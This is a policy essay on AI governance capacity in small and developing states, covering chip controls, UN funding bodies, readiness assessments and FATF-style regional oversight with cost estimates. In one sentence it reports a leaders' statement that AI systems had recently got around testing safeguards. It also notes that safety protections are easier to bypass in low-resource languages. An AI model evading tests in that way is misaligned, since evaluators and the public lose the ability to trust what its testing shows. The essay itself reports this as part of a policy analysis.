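European officials had to compare notes and reassure the public with little reliable information, according to *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026), a summary of Politico's reporting by the Azerbaijani outlet Зеркало.az. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, expected Europe to keep getting the most important information late. France and the EU have seats in the network of institutes, but the network mainly deals with methods for testing models, and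 the warnings passed between intelligence agencies. By December 7 the worry had grown, and *The US encryption push unnerves Europe's cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026) reported that European officials and researchers feared having to accept US intelligence agencies as the final judge of Europe's digital security.

There is a decent case for the secrecy. If the US had briefed 190 governments, the details would almost certainly have leaked, and attackers could have used them before anyone had replaced the weak encryption. But a government can plan without knowing how an attack works, as long as it knows which systems to replace first and how soon. Public advice, including the NCSC's *Cryptographic agility*, a post about keeping up with faster changes in cryptography, covers part of this, but it can't give an outside government a way to check whether the official timetable is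 fast enough. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027, while Britain has kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems.

Small states will get part of the fix for free. Whitehouse said that about 70 percent of British internet traffic already has the newer protection, and that people who use reputable services and install automatic updates will get it without doing anything else. The same updates reach phones in Samoa, but they won't reach a custom-built tax database or an old identity-card system. Someone in the government has to know that those systems exist, find out what encryption they use and pay to change it.

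### Foreign data centres and American chips

US export controls restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but for a time Chinese labs could remotely rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere, such as in Southeast Asia. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese lab Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all remote access to chips abroad.

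It is unclear how much the host governments knew about these customers, but they had plenty of control over the buildings. A large data centre needs land, planning permission and a grid connection, and its servers have to pass through customs. An energy regulator can estimate how many chips are inside. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling, a 60-megawatt site could run about 40,000 of them. But the regulator can't tell from electricity use who the customer is or what it is training. To find out, the host would have to make the operator check its customers and keep records, much as banks must under the FATF's rules.

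Malaysia has attracted many data centres. In July 2025 its trade ministry began requiring permits to export or re-export advanced American AI chips. The rule helps to stop smugglers from shipping the chips onward, but it did not cover customers who rent them remotely, because the chips stay where they are.

Lack of capacity is only part of the explanation. Renting computing power to a Chinese company may be legal in the host country, which gets investment and tax revenue from it. The US government considers the practice a security risk, but the host may not. The new rule attaches conditions to the chips, so Washington decides who needs a licence wherever the data centre is, even if the host disagrees. The host still matters for enforcement, because American inspectors can't enter a data centre in another country without permission.

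### Kenya and Niue

Kenya has agencies for several of the five tasks. Its Data Protection Act of 2019 created a data commissioner and gives people some protection against decisions made entirely by a computer. The Communications Authority runs a national cyber response team. In March 2025 the government published an AI strategy for 2025 to 2030. The strategy focuses on digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation, with governance as a support for these areas.

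Kenyan authorities have also shown that a country can act against a technology company without frontier expertise. In 2023 the government suspended Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's eyes to prove that they were human and paid them in cryptocurrency. In 2025 the High Court ordered the project to delete the data it had collected in Kenya, under the data commissioner's supervision. The case was about consent and privacy, which a data regulator understands. Deciding whether a new model could help someone attack Kenya's power grid would take frontier expertise, and for that the country's membership in the network is probably more useful than anything it could build alone.

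The totals above leave out the Pacific island of Niue because it isn't a UN member. Niue doesn't need a full set of AI agencies. A 60-megawatt data centre would draw 37.5 kilowatts for every resident, so nobody is likely to build one there unnoticed. But it could use one official who receives warnings from abroad, makes sure that government systems get updated and knows where to send an incident report. That official would probably have two or three other jobs, because Niue's agencies are so small that they could hardly spare anyone to work only on AI.

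### Harm at home and risk to others

The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) states that no single state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier models. That is true, but it covers two problems that need different responses.

Much of the missing oversight would protect the country's own people. A welfare office may wrongly cut off families because of faulty software, or criminals may use cloned voices to empty savings accounts. Other countries have humanitarian reasons to help but face little danger themselves. The government has its own reasons to prevent these harms, and the agencies suited to the work are ordinary regulators, courts and police.

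Other gaps put foreigners at risk. A data centre may rent computing power to a group whose own government would have stopped it, or hackers may attack a hospital abroad through a badly protected government server. As with money laundering, the country that pays for better controls gets only part of the benefit, so outside money or pressure is easier to justify for these gaps.

The second kind of risk is less evenly spread in AI than in finance. Nearly every country has banks that can send money abroad, but few have a company that develops advanced models or a data centre big enough to train one. For those two risks, a handful of states matter far more than most of the 118 in the UN's count. Attacks and fraud are the exception, because criminals can run them from almost anywhere with rented computers. A country with weak police could shelter AI-aided fraud against foreigners even if it has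 few chips, much as Cambodia was home to Huione's money laundering.

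## What help with AI oversight can these states get?

A government with no AI specialists can get plenty of advice. UN agencies will assess how ready the country is for AI, a UN scientific panel will summarise the research, and officials can attend a global meeting on AI rules. It is much harder to find anyone who will test a model, inspect a company or pay a local regulator's salary. The largest sums on offer are still promises, mostly for computing power, skills and wider use of AI.

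| Source of help | Status in December 2026 | Reach | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | operating | reports open to everyone | a preliminary report and two briefs |
| UN Global Dialogue | operating | all 193 UN members | one meeting, in July 2026 |
| UNESCO readiness assessments | operating | over 50 countries at various stages | national reports with recommendations |
| UNDP landscape assessments | operating | 26 completed, 10 under way | national reports and a comparison |
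| UN network of training centres | being set up | over 20 countries have nominated centres | none yet |
| Global Fund for AI | proposed | poorest and most vulnerable states first | none |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | treaty signed | 36 signatories | none yet |
| Manchester Compact | planned for 2027 | G20 members first | none |

### The UN's panel and its global meeting

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The Panel assesses evidence about AI's abilities, benefits and risks. The Dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and campaigners.

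The Panel has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 applicants, according to the Digital Cooperation Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). It first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on July 1. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven areas the report covered, including security, the economy and human rights. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the Panel.

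This gives a ministry with no AI researchers a free assessment that it could not write itself. But the Panel doesn't test models on a government's behalf or rate how well a government oversees AI. Its reports are also more useful for drafting laws than for responding to emergencies. The Panel acknowledged that by the time evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. Officials trying to understand the encryption warnings in early December needed advice within days.

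The UN AI panel's influence will also depend on whether governments trust it. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such panels lose authority when they fail to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, with about 1,500 delegates. Its clearest achievement was bringing in countries new to AI discussions. UN Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in one, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

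The Dialogue's concrete results were modest. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports mostly general appeals for cooperation. States and UN agencies did launch a coalition to protect children's rights, according to 5Rights' *Leaders recommit to protecting children's rights at first UN AI Summit*. Song Haitao, a Panel member who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, told the meeting that developing countries generally lacked the capacity for technical evaluation, safety audits and standard-setting, Xinhua reported in Chinese. Participants can discuss that gap, but the Dialogue has no staff to send to those countries. It next meets in New York in May 2027.

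The UN is asking donors for voluntary contributions to both bodies, partly through the Digital Cooperation Fund, which has existed since 2023. By March 2026 governments and foundations had committed US$8.6 million for all the fund's programmes, or roughly US$3.7 million a year. That annual sum is less than the IMF's anti-money-laundering fund spent in its slow year to April 2026. UN agencies also lend their own staff, so the total effort is larger, but some of the new money has to pay for delegates' travel.

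Another of the Digital Cooperation Fund's programmes offers more practical help. It has published over 250 good practices for preventing exclusion and surveillance in digital identity, payment and similar public systems, each linked to a measurable outcome. Nine countries are applying them and 16 more have asked for support. A welfare office that uses AI to screen claims will probably draw on records from these systems, so the practices could prevent some exclusion and surveillance there too. Governments adopt them voluntarily, though, and the programme wants to raise US$4 million for 2026.

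### A fund without money

A UN advisory body proposed a global AI fund and a capacity-building network in 2024, according to IISD, a sustainable development think tank. *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report by UN Secretary-General Guterres, describes how the fund might work. The fund would start with US$1 billion to US$3 billion and spend two to four years helping the least prepared countries reach a minimum level of skills, computing power, data and models. It would also help each of them write a national strategy and take part in international work.

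The UN counts 92 members as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small island states. If the fund were split equally among them, each would get US$11 million to US$33 million. For most of their finance ministries, that would be a substantial programme, far larger than anything the IMF's anti-money-laundering fund offers.

But the fund doesn't exist yet. In February 2026 Guterres named a target of US$3 billion at a summit in New Delhi, according to UN India. In July he said he would soon present recommendations, and in November he still described the fund as a proposal. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to raise the money. The UN's tracker, *Objective 5.9*, marks the first milestone as completed because Guterres submitted his report.

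The 2025 report suggests some inventive ways to raise money, including bonds, debt relief in return for spending on AI, and a voluntary contribution from technology companies of 0.01 to 0.05 percent of certain transactions. At the lower rate, raising US$1 billion would require contributions on US$10 trillion of transactions. The report cites a charge on airline tickets that has raised over US$2.5 billion for global health since 2006. That is about US$130 million a year, and at that pace the AI fund would take almost eight years to raise US$1 billion.

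The network is further along. More than 20 countries, including China, have nominated centres for it, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. The centres are supposed to share expertise and help countries build their own. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, called for "a networked approach to capacity-building" at an event described in Research ICT Africa's *A networked approach to capacity building* (2025). The network is cheap because universities and ministries already employ the teachers. Whether it helps with oversight depends on what the centres teach. A course on building farming apps, for example, won't teach a regulator how to investigate them.

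### Readiness assessments

UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, helps governments assess how prepared they are to use AI ethically. Its method covers laws, institutions, research, infrastructure and skills. All UNESCO members approved the ethical principles behind the method in 2021. When UNESCO published Chile's assessment, one of the early ones, it was working with more than fifty countries, but these were at every stage of the process and fewer had a finished report.

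Chile's assessment took about a year and recommended changes to the country's AI policy and institutions. The government updated its policy and sent an AI bill to Congress in May 2024. UNESCO hopes for this sort of follow-up, but Chile already had an AI policy and capable ministries, and might have done much of this anyway.

Later assessments have contributed to plans more often than to working regulators. El Salvador's assessment is contributing to a national roadmap, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*. Cambodia was still working on a data protection law when its report came out, according to the OECD's entry for the *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026). An assessment can show such a country that it has a gap, but the country still has to pass the law and then hire people to apply it.

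The UN Development Programme (UNDP) offers a similar service. Its *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 assessments completed between 2024 and 2026, with ten more under way. The two agencies may be asking the same few officials many of the same questions, and small ministries have the least time to answer them twice. Guterres's 2025 report warned about this kind of duplication between funders.

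The main limitation of these assessments is that governments request them and help to write them. UNESCO worked with El Salvador's national AI agency and with India's technology ministry on those countries' reports. Cooperation gives the assessors access to information and makes officials more likely to accept the advice, but it is awkward for assessors to write that a ministry they are working with is ignoring its own law. The country doesn't go before a meeting of other governments, as it does in a mutual evaluation in finance, and it faces few consequences if it ignores the recommendations.

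Outside funding also affects which countries get assessed, and some of it has gone to countries other than those with the fewest officials. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, supported UNESCO's work in Chile, Brazil, Senegal and Morocco, and later in India, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment*.

### Regional strategies

The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in July 2024. The strategy encourages the union's 55 members to write national strategies, train people, develop African data and manage AI's risks. It is guidance, and the African Union has no inspectors to check whether members follow it.

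ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, published a voluntary guide to AI governance and ethics in the same year. The guide is mainly for organisations that design or use AI, and covers matters such as assigning responsibility and deciding when a person should review a decision. In October 2025, ASEAN's leaders also agreed to create an AI safety network, which is meant for cooperation between members and has no authority over companies.

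Latin American and Caribbean ministers have met on AI since 2023 with help from UNESCO. Parliaments have also begun to work together. At a workshop in Anguilla, delegates from eight Caribbean and Atlantic legislatures and the UK approved priorities for parliamentary work on AI. CPA UK's *Workshop Outcome Statement on Responsible AI and Parliamentary Actions in the Caribbean* lists training for members and staff as one of these priorities. Parliamentary questioning is a cheap and underrated form of oversight, and legislators who understand AI can question a minister about a bad contract.

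None of these three regional arrangements routinely tests advanced models, evaluates its members' oversight or supervises AI companies. The European Union does supervise developers of large models through its AI Office, but it has a common legal system, a large budget and a market that companies don't want to lose. States elsewhere may benefit when a developer fixes a model for Europe, but they have no say in what the AI Office investigates.

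### Offers from Britain and China

The AI safety institutes have run some joint tests of AI models. In 2025 Singapore's institute led one in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. This work is probably more useful to a country outside the institutes' network than another strategy document, because the results apply wherever people speak those languages. But such tests cover only a few models and kinds of harm, and developers soon replace the models.

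*We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced on November 30 that Andy Burnham was opening the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute to other countries. It didn't say how many staff would be available, which countries could ask for them or who would pay. The government also put another £500 million, mainly domestic spending, into testing advanced AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting British schools, hospitals and councils.

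Burnham wants G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs the group in 2027. Governments would commit to ensuring that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers report risks and incidents openly, that independent experts check how developers manage the risks, and that AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. If major powers agreed to these rules and applied them to their own companies, which is a lot to ask, poor states would benefit without hiring anyone. About half of the G20's member countries are developing or emerging economies, and the African Union has had a seat since 2023, but no low-income country is a member in its own right. The countries with the fewest regulators may therefore have little influence on what the companies must share with them.

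China's offer centres on a new organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which its Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) describes as an independent intergovernmental body that will follow the purposes of the UN Charter. Brazil, Russia and Serbia were among the 29 countries that signed the founding agreement on July 16. Seven more (Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam) signed on July 31, according to Fudan University (2026). The total of 36 is about as many countries as the institutes' network covers if every EU member is counted.

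Xi Jinping also promised to work with international bodies in Asia, Africa and Latin America to give developing countries opportunities in AI, DW reported. China has valuable knowledge to share, since its companies publish many of the best models that anyone can download and adapt. The new organisation could train regulators too, though Xi's speech concentrated on fair access. A government that learns about AI from a major supplier, whether Chinese or American, still needs someone independent to tell it when that supplier's product is unsafe.

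Companies' own offers raise the same problem. The United Nations report suggests that firms could provide computing credits or training cheaply in exchange for access to new markets and talent. This may be a good deal for a ministry that wants to use AI, but a company has little reason to teach officials how to find faults in its products. Germany's development agency offers regulators better training, a five-part course that covers ways to assess algorithms' effects, rules for buying AI and supervised trials of new products. The UN report says that over 87 percent of graduates implemented national AI strategies within 18 months. That figure is hard to interpret because one official rarely implements a national strategy alone, and a country can have a strategy without supervising anyone.

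### What the money is for

No one publishes reliable figures that separate money for AI oversight from money for AI adoption. Donors' stated purposes give a rough idea of the split, but the table mixes committed money with money that donors have only discussed.

| Source | Amount | Stage | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa's planned AI fund | US$60 billion | announced in 2025 | computing, skills and businesses across the continent |
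| Global Fund for AI | US$1–3 billion | proposed | computing, data, models and skills |
| United Arab Emirates' initiative for Africa | US$1 billion | announced in 2025 | digital infrastructure, government services and productivity |
| UN Digital Cooperation Fund | US$8.6 million | committed by March 2026 | AI governance, safer public systems and other digital cooperation |

The Emirati initiative alone is about 116 times the size of the Digital Cooperation Fund, only part of which is for AI governance. BABL AI's *UAE Announces $1 Billion 'AI for Development' Initiative at G20 Summit* (2025) mentions no separate sum for regulators. Guterres's 2025 report covered a group of announcements that included the African plan, and warned that several of them didn't identify where the money would come from. Even if the African plan covered all of Africa, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing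 from the recent announcements.

The design of the Global Fund also puts adoption first. The UN report sorts countries into five levels, from almost no AI capacity to developing the most advanced models. The minimum package for the lowest level is meant to help officials write better laws. But legal protections against discrimination and effective ways to complain appear mainly in the steps towards the fourth level, by which time a country is already adopting AI systematically. People who lose a benefit because of faulty software need a way to complain well before that.

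Donors could fix this cheaply. If the fund raised only US$1 billion and reserved 5 percent for oversight, the 92 vulnerable states would share US$50 million. Each would get about US$136,000 a year for four years, nearly twice what the IMF's anti-money-laundering fund planned to spend on its average country. In many poor countries, that could pay for a few officials to handle complaints and check public contracts, provided they didn't leave for better-paid jobs. It wouldn't be enough for a testing institute.

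### Is access more urgent?

Many governments and companies think that poor countries' main problem is too little AI. About two billion people were still offline in 2026. According to the Panel's figures in Boechat (2026), *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems*, 28.8 percent of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI between April and June, compared with 16.2 percent in the Global South. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a UN summit in Barbados in November that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety" but that its spread in the Global South needed to speed up.

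Smith's company sells AI, but the argument doesn't depend on its interests. A clinic with no doctor may gain more from an imperfect diagnostic tool than a clinic with five doctors would, because its alternative is worse. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a UN summary of the Panel's November brief, reports documented benefits from specialised AI systems in health and agriculture. A paper on the website of WATHI, a West African think tank, argues that markets alone won't close the gap in an acceptable time. A government with thirty computer specialists also gives up useful work elsewhere if it moves ten of them into a regulator.

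The declaration from February's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi reflects these priorities. It stresses human capital and wider access alongside trustworthy AI (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). According to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), 86 countries support the declaration, but it includes no concrete commitments to regulate.

People will adopt AI whether or not their governments feel ready. If 16.2 percent of working-age people in the Global South already use generative AI, they are mostly doing so through phones and foreign companies, regardless of national strategy. According to UNIN's summary, the Panel's brief also found that models perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and that users can get around safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data.

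Suppose a health ministry tests a chatbot in English, finds dangerous advice in 2 of every 100 answers, and accepts that rate. The chatbot then handles 50,000 questions a month, 40,000 of them in a local language in which the rate is 8 in 100. The ministry expects 1,000 dangerous answers a month and gets 3,400. If nurses who speak the language had written 500 test questions first, they would have found about 40 dangerous answers instead of the expected 10. A small team could do this in a few weeks, and it might well have made the chatbot useful as well as safer, because the developer would have known what to fix.

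Much of the oversight a poor state needs first is of this kind, and it competes with adoption less than the debate suggests. The data and skills that help a university adapt a model to a local language also help it test the model. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the Panel found that data and its governance have the highest reuse value but attract the least investment. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at the Barbados summit proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. A government could reserve some time on those chips for testing at little extra cost.

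Governments can also gain some oversight through the contracts they sign when buying AI. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the summit that in an emergency governments should be able to cut off a model they have bought, and that this had to be "a condition of the sale". A government can write such a clause with a competent lawyer and doesn't need a testing laboratory. But a hospital that depends on the model may not be able to switch it off safely, and the clause wouldn't stop a criminal abroad from using the same model to attack a Barbadian bank. Barbados is also a small customer, so a company might give up the sale rather than accept the clause.

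Even in rich countries, creating an office doesn't guarantee that anyone checks AI systems. Boechat reports OECD figures showing that 83 percent of member countries have bodies responsible for the public sector's use of AI, but only 39 percent require a risk assessment before deployment. A poor state could do better than many of them by requiring a short local test before any public agency uses AI for health advice, benefits or policing, and refusing to pay the supplier until someone has run the test.

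## Would regional bodies on the FATF model work for AI?

A regional AI body could be useful, but probably not if it copied the FATF's whole system. Governments have no agreed AI standard to evaluate each other against, and many have no specialist agency to evaluate. The obvious penalty, cutting off chips or models, would have little effect on some weak states and badly hurt others. Short reviews, a shared technical team and light duties for most states look more promising than a full round of mutual evaluations.

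### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the most detailed plan based partly on the FATF. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions and normally leave national regulators to inspect companies. The plan excludes military AI.

The organisation would first set minimum standards. In Trager and colleagues' sketch, each state would have to license the development of models trained with more than about 10²⁴ calculations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre couldn't rent computing power to an unlicensed company, and it would have to report customers who trained frontier models.

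Auditors would then check whether a state had adopted the standards and could enforce them. They would probably also assess results, much as the FATF does in its effectiveness ratings.

Trade restrictions would put pressure on states that failed certification. Certified states would refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified state. They could also stop exporting advanced chips and models to uncertified states.

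Each government would rather leave it to others to punish a rule-breaker. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making the trade bans a condition of certification, so that every certified state has them in its own law. A government that wanted to spare a friendly country would have to change that law and risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a few big markets left, many others could follow.

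For states that can't build a regulator, the organisation would monitor companies on request, while the state kept the power to punish them. But the organisation would then be certifying states partly on the basis of its own inspections. This is why ICAO refused to let one of its offices carry out inspections in the Pacific. Trager and colleagues would put certification and monitoring in separate branches, which helps, though both would still belong to the same organisation.

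Proponents of FATF-style systems cite a rise in compliance with the FATF Recommendations, from 36 percent of countries in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022, as evidence that such systems work. The rise mostly reflects laws and institutions. Effectiveness was much lower, especially among the regional bodies' members. The FATF's record is therefore better evidence that outside pressure can produce AI laws than that it can produce working AI regulators.

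### Later proposals and a critic

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes enforcing regulation by restricting chip sales. An international agency would certify each state's regulation of frontier AI, and members of a "Secure Chips Agreement" would not sell large quantities of the most advanced chips to uncertified states. Belfield is concerned that a state could set itself up as a "compute haven", the AI equivalent of a tax haven, and attract developers who want to avoid rules elsewhere.

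Belfield borrows from nuclear controls, but Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, thinks finance is the better model. Wagman, who once chaired the FATF's risk group, points out that nuclear weapons came from state programmes at identifiable sites, while private companies build AI on commercial infrastructure around the world. The FATF evaluates only states, but under Wagman's proposal, expert panels from the public and private sectors would judge both states and companies by results. Those that complied would gain market access. Wagman doesn't explain how a state with no regulator would meet the criteria.

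Each comparison fits part of the problem. A huge training site is about as hard to hide as a nuclear plant, while renting chips through a chain of companies looks more like banking.

Few of these writers say much about regional bodies. One exception is Shankar, who argues in *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7* that regional organisations should adapt global AI standards because the risks in Southeast Asia may differ from those in the Middle East. In Shankar's proposal, national AI safety institutes would play a role similar to that of financial intelligence units. Shankar also notes that critics find the FATF slow to react to new methods of crime, and warns that this would be a worse fault in AI.

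The American think tank SCSP also proposes peer review of national AI regulators, with market consequences for members that don't comply. Only the founders and states that are home to a sufficiently advanced model would be full members. Their votes would rise with the number of qualifying AI organisations they host. Most weak states would therefore have even less say than they have in the FATF, where their regional bodies can speak on policy.

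In September 2026, leaders who called for mandatory testing of frontier models also raised the possibility of an international oversight body, as Stanciuc reported. The text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, warned that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards. In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) supported the testing but had doubts about the proposed body, preferring national and regional evaluation centres connected by common methods.

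The model here comes from internet security. After a self-spreading program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, incident-response teams formed in many countries and industries. Since 1990, a forum called FIRST has helped these teams share information but has not run them. This arrangement is an attractive precedent for a region that has a few good universities but can't afford a large agency.

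But a response team can examine an attack on its own network without asking anyone, whereas an evaluation centre in Nairobi needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased American model. Komaitis wants to accredit centres that can handle frontier systems safely and give them controlled access. The network would need at least a modest central body to accredit them and persuade companies to accept the accreditation.

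The World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai might also try to evaluate states. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, discussed a proposed version with authority to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance. It is unclear whether the organisation that 36 countries have signed up to will use such powers.

### What could replace the parts of the financial system?

| Part | In finance | In AI today | Possible substitute |
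|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40 Recommendations | many guides and national laws, no common test for states | a short list of duties |
| Agency to evaluate | financial intelligence unit and bank supervisor in nearly every state | a few safety institutes | cyber, data protection and telecoms agencies |
| Evidence | inspections, convictions, confiscations | few comparable records | incident reports and checks on public contracts |
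| Penalty | more costly or restricted foreign banking | no common penalty | access to chips, cloud services or models |

The G7 published principles and a code of conduct for advanced AI in October 2023, but these apply to the organisations that build it. An evaluator can't use them to judge whether Malawi's government is doing its job.

Researchers have begun to write tests for governments' AI policies. One of these, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), scores features of a policy on five levels. For international cooperation, a policy with no provisions gets the bottom level, and one with mechanisms for joint research, information sharing and coordinated policy gets the top. A government could score well by hiring a good consultant to write the policy, even if it lacked the capacity to carry it out.

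*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring results. Its measures include whether a country has taken part in joint AI investigations since 2024 and whether its courts or agencies have issued decisions about foreign AI providers. Such evidence is harder to fake, but a small country that has had no serious cases would score badly, much as Niue struggles to show results against money laundering.

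The FATF took 23 years to get from its first Recommendations to its current method for judging effectiveness. AI governance can't take that long, so a regional body would do better to start by checking a few things that are easy to observe: whether someone in the government receives warnings and acts on them, whether a person who lost a benefit because of faulty software can complain to a human being, and whether the state knows who owns its large data centres and the owners know their customers.

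A standard like this would also stay current longer than one that named particular tests. Belfield expects a new generation of frontier models every one to two years, and a mutual evaluation takes about 15 months, so those tests could be out of date before the first report came out.

Secrecy would be a bigger problem than in finance. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left out defence and national security because governments often don't publish those rules, and an unpublished rule "cannot be distinguished from non-existence". A ministry could tell evaluators that it had good arrangements for dealing with AI-aided attacks but couldn't show them, and this claim would sometimes be true.

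The missing agencies matter less than they seem to, because existing offices can do much of the work. Requiring every member to have a safety institute would probably create many institutes that exist mostly in name, with very few people who can test a model.

### Chips, cloud services and models as leverage

Foreign banks are voluntarily more cautious with customers in grey-listed countries because those customers bring extra cost and risk. A cloud company would have a similar reason for caution only if its home government made it responsible for what its customers did.

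Chips offer the strongest leverage over countries that want large data centres. Belfield notes that there are few major chipmaking countries outside China, and that companies have to keep buying new chips because old ones soon fall behind. A ban on the most advanced AI chips also wouldn't affect phones or hospital computers, because those chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips.

For the same reason, a chip ban wouldn't put pressure on a country that buys none of these chips, so it wouldn't make that country's government police AI-aided fraud. A data centre that already has its chips could also keep running them for years after its host country lost its certificate.

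The United States would control most of this leverage. Its licensing rules already cover chips in other countries' data centres. If a West African body certified a member and Washington still refused to let the member have chips, certification would lose much of its appeal. Belfield concedes that critics could see the scheme as unfair, and expects countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent the limits.

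Restricting cloud services and models would affect more countries, because ministries, banks and students everywhere use them. Shankar suggests doing this in countries where using advanced AI is risky, but says the G7 would first have to agree much more closely on AI and data protection. The June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models showed that a government can cut off access quickly. But it can't withdraw a model people have already downloaded, and a criminal can get around a ban by renting servers abroad under a false name, which would be harder for a clinic using a translation tool.

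The import ban in the 2023 plan applies to AI from uncertified countries, so a Kenyan exporter that uses an American model might be safe as long as the United States had a certificate, even if Kenya did not. The ban would therefore most affect countries that develop AI themselves. The export ban would affect everyone else, and the countries least able to pass the audit would lose access to tools they need.

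Rewards look better suited to governments that are willing but short of staff. A region that passed a review could get subsidised chips, early warnings or access to models for its testers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes chips with built-in verification and suggests that development banks fund trials of them in public health, farming advice and schools. Rewards do little to influence a government that profits from lax rules, so chip exporters would still need to be able to ban sales to a state that knowingly shelters dangerous work.

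### How much do weak states matter?

Frontier training is much harder to move to a weak state than dirty money is. In 2024, Belfield thought governments could concentrate on five to ten of the biggest companies, and estimated that the largest training run in 2030 might need 5 gigawatts of power, about 83 times as much as the 60-megawatt data centre in the earlier example. A country with weak regulators and an unreliable grid is unlikely to host a run that size.

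A smaller site can still do quite a lot. Suppose that a 60-megawatt site has 40,000 chips and that each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. Together they perform 1.6 × 10¹⁹ a second. The time needed for a training run of 10²⁶ calculations, a common threshold for extra government scrutiny, is

10²⁶ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁹) = 6.25 million seconds, or about 72 days.

Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, which the same site could perform in about two weeks. A frontier training run in 2030, estimated at 2 × 10²⁹ calculations, would take the site almost 400 years. A country hosting one medium-sized data centre could therefore miss a training run that many governments would want to know about, but the site would be too small for a run at the 2030 frontier.

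Relocation is AI's nearest equivalent to money laundering. If several large markets required licences and one country with cheap electricity did not, developers could move some of their training there. Chinese companies' use of rented chips in Southeast Asia shows that customers can use data centres in other countries. The host country's rules would then matter to people far outside its region.

Many more states could host the training of dangerous models if it took less computing power. If the computing needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations now would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ after four years. A thousand of the same chips could do that in 36 days, on about 1.5 megawatts of power. An inspector could easily overlook a facility that small. The leading models would be much stronger by then, but a model at today's level would still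 be dangerous if it could design a biological weapon. Belfield accepts that more efficient algorithms, or better ways to spread training across many sites, would weaken the case for controlling AI through chips.

Openly released models pose a different problem because people in 200 jurisdictions can run copies and remove some of the safeguards. The best place to prevent harm is the developer's home country, before release. After release, a weak state can still help by investigating fraud and securing its own servers, which takes ordinary police and cybersecurity staff.

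Weak states therefore matter a good deal for attacks and fraud, somewhat for data centres, and so far very little for frontier training. A regional body that mostly assessed whether each member could oversee a frontier developer would neglect the areas where weak states matter more.

### What one regional body might cost

A body with 20 members that copied ESAAMLG's methods and evaluated every member in seven years would start about 2.9 evaluations a year. At 3.75 expert-years each, these would require 10.7 secretariat experts. The estimate below also includes five posts for follow-up, training and administration. It uses assumed costs of US$200,000 a year for each post and another US$200,000 per evaluation for travel and translation.

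A short review would take two experts six months (one expert-year) and cost US$100,000 in travel and translation. It would cover a few duties instead of 11 broad outcomes. The testing team has ten people, the minimum used earlier for a national institute. A team shared by nine regional bodies is assumed to have 30 people because it would have to cover many more languages.

| Design for 20 members | Paid posts | Cost per year | Per member |
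|---|---|---|---|
| Full evaluation every seven years | 15.7 | US$3.7 million | US$186,000 |
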